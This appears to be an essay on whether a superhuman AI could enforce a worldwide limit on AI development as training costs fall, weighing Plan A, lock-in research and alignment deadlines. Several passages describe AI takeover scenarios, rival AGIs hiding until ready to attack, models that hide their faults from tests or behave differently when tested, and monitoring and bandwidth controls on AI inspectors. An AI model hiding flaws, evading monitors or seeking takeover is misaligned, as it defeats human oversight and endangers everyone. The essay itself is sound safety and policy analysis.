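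Seth Herd's 2024 essay *If we solve alignment do we die anyway* more hopefully expects the first AGIs to follow their owners' orders and to improve fairly slowly. Such an AGI could not destroy every chip at once. Its owners would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking and then monitor everyone. This might fail or start a nuclear war, and the owners might not dare to try. AGIs able to improve themselves would then spread until somebody told one to hide, grow stronger and take over. After discussing the problem with readers, Herd was left hoping that the first people to speak to a superhuman AGI would be alarmed enough to declare a worldwide moratorium. They would share the benefits of their AGI to win over other governments and use it to enforce the moratorium with minimal force.

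### Winning the race in order to stop it

Few people who want their country to win the AI race say they would use the victory to stop everyone else. *The free world must prevail*, a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage and that every month of lead will also help with safety. A country would need such a lead to enforce a ban alone, but having it would not commit the country to doing so.

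In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks supporters of a race what they would do with a lead of a year or two. They could hack rival programmes, seek approval for air strikes, share the technology, or enjoy rapid economic growth until the others caught up. Gwern does not accept "ask the AGI for ideas" as an answer, because its only workable suggestions may be ones the winner has already refused to carry out. The atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent, since the United States alone had it from 1945 to 1949 and did not use that monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

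Racing could also make the enforcer less safe. *The Hopium Wars*, an essay against this strategy, argues that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. An enforcer built in a hurry is especially dangerous because nobody could correct it.

The closest recent proposal relies on a treaty instead of a race. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, companies in the United States and China keep training stronger models in monitored data centres, under a ceiling that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop making the models stronger, at the level of the most brilliant people, and spend about ten years using them to solve alignment. Around 2040, once they are very confident that their AIs are aligned, the governments hand over to AI what the post calls the "sovereignty layer". Human leaders would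 still decide policy, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and could refuse to launch them if leaders ordered a launch for no reason.

The plan has to finish within a few decades partly because better chips and algorithms may eventually let people train dangerous AI on academic hardware. No agreement designed to withstand cheating could survive that, because anyone might be hiding a few scattered machines. The group behind the scenario, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, therefore accepts much of the argument from falling costs but concludes that humans should enforce the limit first and hand enforcement to AI later. The group puts the chance of governments following something like its plan at 5 to 20 percent, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Kokotajlo.

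### How an enforcer could keep up with falling costs

As dangerous projects shrink, inspectors have to check more computers, but AI could make the checking very cheap. By the earlier estimate, 16 H100s can run 200 copies of a model like DeepSeek-R1. At the March 2026 rent of $2.35 an hour per chip, each copy costs about 19 cents an hour, compared with about $100 for a human inspector paid $200,000 a year. If 150 million gaming cards each produced a monthly record of their work, and a model spent ten minutes on each record, reading them all would cost about $56 million a year. R1 may not be good enough for this, but a better model could cost hundreds of times as much to run and still be no more expensive than a person. People or robots would still have to visit suspicious buildings.

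AI inspectors could also intrude less on privacy than human inspectors. A person remembers the files they look through, but a model could report only whether it found forbidden training, and its operators could then erase everything else. Herd suggests that a coalition of AGIs might have to watch the whole world. Herd cites Steve Omohundro's proposal to protect privacy with encryption, but does not know whether it would work. People would also need a way to confirm that the system had discarded their data.

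Greater intelligence cannot make up for missing evidence, however. A satellite picture of an ordinary office doesn't show whether there is a rack of chips in a cupboard. Finding projects that small would take sensors or reporting software close to the machines. AI would help most with evidence that governments already hold but lack the staff to study, such as customs, sales and electricity records.

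An enforcer that did its own research could discover training methods that need little computing before violators did. Human regulators have to guess how little a secret method might need. If the enforcer's research were three years ahead of everyone else's, and the computing needed fell threefold a year, it could lower the compute threshold 27-fold in advance. But somebody might steal the methods it discovered. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its scenario raised a similar problem. If American and Chinese officials were stationed in each other's laboratories and one laboratory discovered an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would learn the method and could use it in secret.

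If a violator did train a dangerous model, the enforcer would usually have much more computing. Suppose it controlled the 98.5 percent of AI chips that Plan A's authors think governments could locate, and a single violator had all the rest. The enforcer would have 66 times as much computing. If it stopped improving and the computing needed to match it fell threefold each year, the violator would catch up after:

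   *ln 66 / ln 3 = 3.8 years*

If training costs fell tenfold a year, catching up with the enforcer would take 1.8 years. The enforcer therefore has to keep improving or stop others from improving. Goertzel's nanny could only do the second, because it must not rapidly increase its own intelligence. Even if costs fell only 1.3-fold a year, the reduction would compound to more than 10^22-fold over the nanny's 200-year term, so training costs would probably reach their lowest possible level long before the term ended. The nanny would have to suppress research and control chips, as human enforcers would.

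### Keeping a rule in force for millions of years

An enforcer must also keep pursuing its original goal. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman studied whether AI could make values or rules extremely stable, which they call lock-in, and concluded that institutions run by AGI could faithfully pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

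Human institutions drift because people die, change their minds and reinterpret what the founders meant. Computers can store a detailed statement of the founders' goals in many places and repair copying errors by comparing the copies. If the copies are far enough apart, no local disaster can destroy them all. Earlier versions of an AI can check the decisions of later ones, and the institution can restore an old version if a new one departs from the founders' goals.

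Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of going wrong before the next check, and the copies decide by majority vote. With three copies, the chance that most go wrong is about 3 × 0.01^2, or 0.03 percent. With seven, it is about 35 × 0.01^4, or one in three million. This works only if the copies fail independently. Identical copies that share a hidden flaw will all go wrong together, and error correction will preserve the flaw along with everything else.

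Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss what would be feasible under demanding conditions. Developers must be able to build AGI that really pursues the goals it receives. A large majority of the world's economic and military powers must agree to create the institution and give it the means to defend itself. Even then, the institution would last only until some outside force overpowered it or its own goals required it to stop. Anyone who had met the first two conditions would already have overcome the main obstacles to enforcing a limit on AI, so the analysis explains how an AI enforcer could last but not how to establish one.

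The number of such institutions also matters. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a later essay, predicts that several new ways of making institutions permanent will arrive in quick succession after an intelligence explosion. One reader asked what would happen if several AI institutions had conflicting values. Two enforcers with different rules about AI might each be stable internally and still fight each other.

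A limit on AI would be harder to preserve than a fixed rule. As training got cheaper, the enforcer would have to keep lowering the compute threshold while staying faithful to the limit's purpose. That takes judgement about what counts as dangerous, which is much of what makes alignment difficult. A limit meant to last only for decades would require far less stability.

### What has to be true

To get from falling costs to a superhuman enforcer, all of the following must hold:

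1. Researchers learn to align a superintelligence before human enforcement fails.
2. Somebody can safely build one, although the limit forbids it.
3. Its lead is large enough to stop cheap rivals before they do irreparable harm.
4. No weaker system could do the job, even with the support of several states.

### Solving alignment before the deadline

Falling costs set a deadline for alignment research. Suppose researchers have a chance *a* of solving alignment in any given year, and human enforcement has a chance *f* of failing. The chance that alignment comes first is roughly:

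   *a / (a + f)*

If *a* is 5 percent and *f* is 10 percent, alignment has a one in three chance of coming first. If the figures are swapped, the chance is two in three. These estimates are too high when research is slow, because *f* rises as training gets cheaper. A stricter limit lowers *f*, but it may also lower *a* by denying researchers the stronger models they want to study or use as assistants.

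Current evidence about *a* is not encouraging. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted an AI company employee who thought Anthropic was trying its best but said "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade to solve it, partly because tests may miss a misaligned AI that hides its faults. He finds it plausible that a billion AI researchers, each thinking 100 times faster than a person, could solve it in a few years, provided they were aligned themselves.

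Plan A allows the pause before superintelligence to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. This is a sensible safety rule, but it doesn't extend the technical deadline, which was about three years away in the illustration with 10,000 hidden chips. Overall, Kokotajlo thinks the world will not solve alignment in time, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments follow the plan.

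### Building what the limit forbids

A superintelligent enforcer would be the kind of system that the limit was meant to prevent. Governments would have to exempt one project from the rules, and everyone would depend on that project to get alignment right. Other states that expected to come under the enforcer's control would have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it finished.

The exemption also changes what the limit is for. If the project succeeded, one system would have a monopoly on capabilities above the dangerous level. Someone who wants a limit to gain time for alignment could accept this, but someone who thinks nobody should ever build superintelligence could not. Most people would have no say in the decision unless their governments negotiated it together. Bostrom also warns that if a singleton turns bad, so does the whole civilisation.

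Plan A would approach superintelligence in stages to reduce the danger. While models are at the level of top human experts, the plan would rely mainly on keeping them inside guarded data centres, where alignment mistakes might be survivable. But it would also require companies to publish how they train their models. A commenter on *AI 2040* objected that people might use newly published techniques to make existing open-weight models dangerous. Publication helps outsiders check safety, but it could therefore also bring the enforcement deadline closer.

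### How much of a lead is enough

A rival weaker than the enforcer is still a threat if it can do irreparable harm before the enforcer stops it. Herd imagines a rival AGI hiding in an automated factory, underground or even far from Earth until it is ready to attack.

One reader saw a contradiction in this, because if the first to attack wins, the leader can perform a pivotal act, and if a pivotal act is too hard, a rival that attacks first cannot keep others from building AGI either. Someone replied that an act can succeed and still be difficult and bloody, so leaders might put it off until it had become even worse. The contradiction also disappears if the rival wants only to destroy, since a group with no hope of ruling the world could still release a pathogen. Another reader accepted that biology favours the attacker but doubted that most other fields do. A large lead is therefore better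 protection against a takeover than against a single act of destruction.

The number of rivals also matters for a superhuman enforcer, as it does for human inspectors. If the enforcer relied on defeating rival AIs after they were trained, it would have more of them to defeat each time training costs fell. It would do better to stop projects before training finished, which would require controlling hardware.

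### Weaker inspectors and joint control

Yudkowsky's claim that no weak AI could enforce the limit assumes the enforcer faces powerful opponents who refuse to cooperate. If the main governments agree on the limit, they can supply the police, courts and armies, and the AI only has to help them find violators. Comparing sales records with declared chips, or checking training logs for signs of tampering, takes sustained effort more than superhuman insight. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first monitoring hardware for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

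Governments could test such inspectors by secretly setting up forbidden clusters and counting how many the inspectors find. If the inspectors found all of 300 such clusters, governments could be 95 percent confident that they would miss no more than about 1 percent of similar ones. Real violators may hide their clusters better, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. But nobody could run even this imperfect test on an enforcer that had to take over the world to do its job.

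Inspectors would not have to be perfectly aligned either. Under Plan A, AIs from different companies and countries would watch each other and refer anything suspicious to people. The data centres' outside connections would be so slow that stealing a model over the network would take decades. To make stealing a terabyte of weights take twenty years, the connection could carry only about 1,600 bytes, or roughly 400 tokens of text, a second. That would severely restrict a model serving millions of customers, but not an inspector that reports only violations. If each report took 1,000 bytes, the inspector could send over 130,000 a day.

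A violator who already had a much stronger AI could probably deceive weaker inspectors, so these inspectors are most useful before anyone has trained a dangerous model. They also cannot find a project that leaves no trace in the data they receive. If an ordinary computer became enough to train a dangerous model, even a superintelligence would have to choose between intrusive monitoring and giving up the limit, unless it could control people or hardware in some new way.

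States could also run the enforcement system jointly. Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified what those companies were doing. Kokotajlo also wants governments to destroy data centres built after the deal if the deal breaks down, so that nobody could use the extra computing to race faster than before. Herd thinks a handful of governments with their own superintelligences could coexist for some time, but not indefinitely unless the AIs found new ways to cooperate. A shared inspector that no single government could switch off or redirect might last longer, because each government would have less reason to fear a surprise. But a government could still cheat outside the system.

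Some people would rely less on AI for enforcement. One participant in the discussion of Plan A preferred to heavily restrict the supply of computing and let algorithmic progress continue more slowly, and guessed that this might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. That much time would be enough for many of the purposes of a temporary limit.

### How hard people think alignment is

People who expect alignment to be extremely hard do not think anyone could build a safe superintelligent enforcer in time. Yudkowsky's argument then points towards a halt to hardware and software progress, which humans would enforce for as long as they could. Another participant in the Plan A discussion suggested scanning the brains of some wise people, running them as software at high speed, and trusting them to become an entity that would prevent superintelligence. This would require choosing the right people instead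 of aligning a machine, but nobody yet has the technology to do it.

Kokotajlo expects alignment to be difficult but solvable with years of help from AI. On that view, humans would enforce the limits first, and monitored AIs would do more of the work as researchers learned to trust them. If alignment takes longer than expected, he would rather extend the pause than hand over to AIs early.

Optimists expect the transition to be easier. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes how developers could first create AI agents as trustworthy as the most trustworthy people, then direct them to solve the remaining alignment problems. If this works quickly, an aligned enforcer could arrive before human enforcement fails. But a limit would also be less necessary, because other developers could probably align their models too. The main remaining danger would be the one Herd raises,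 that somebody gives an obedient AI a terrible order.

The case for a superhuman enforcer is therefore strongest if alignment is easy enough for a careful project to solve before the deadline, but hard enough that careless projects would still cause disasters. It is also fairly strong if alignment is easy but one person with an obedient AI could do irreparable harm. Governments do not know which of these cases they are in. Weaker inspectors would be useful in each, and governments could start building and testing them without first settling how hard alignment is.
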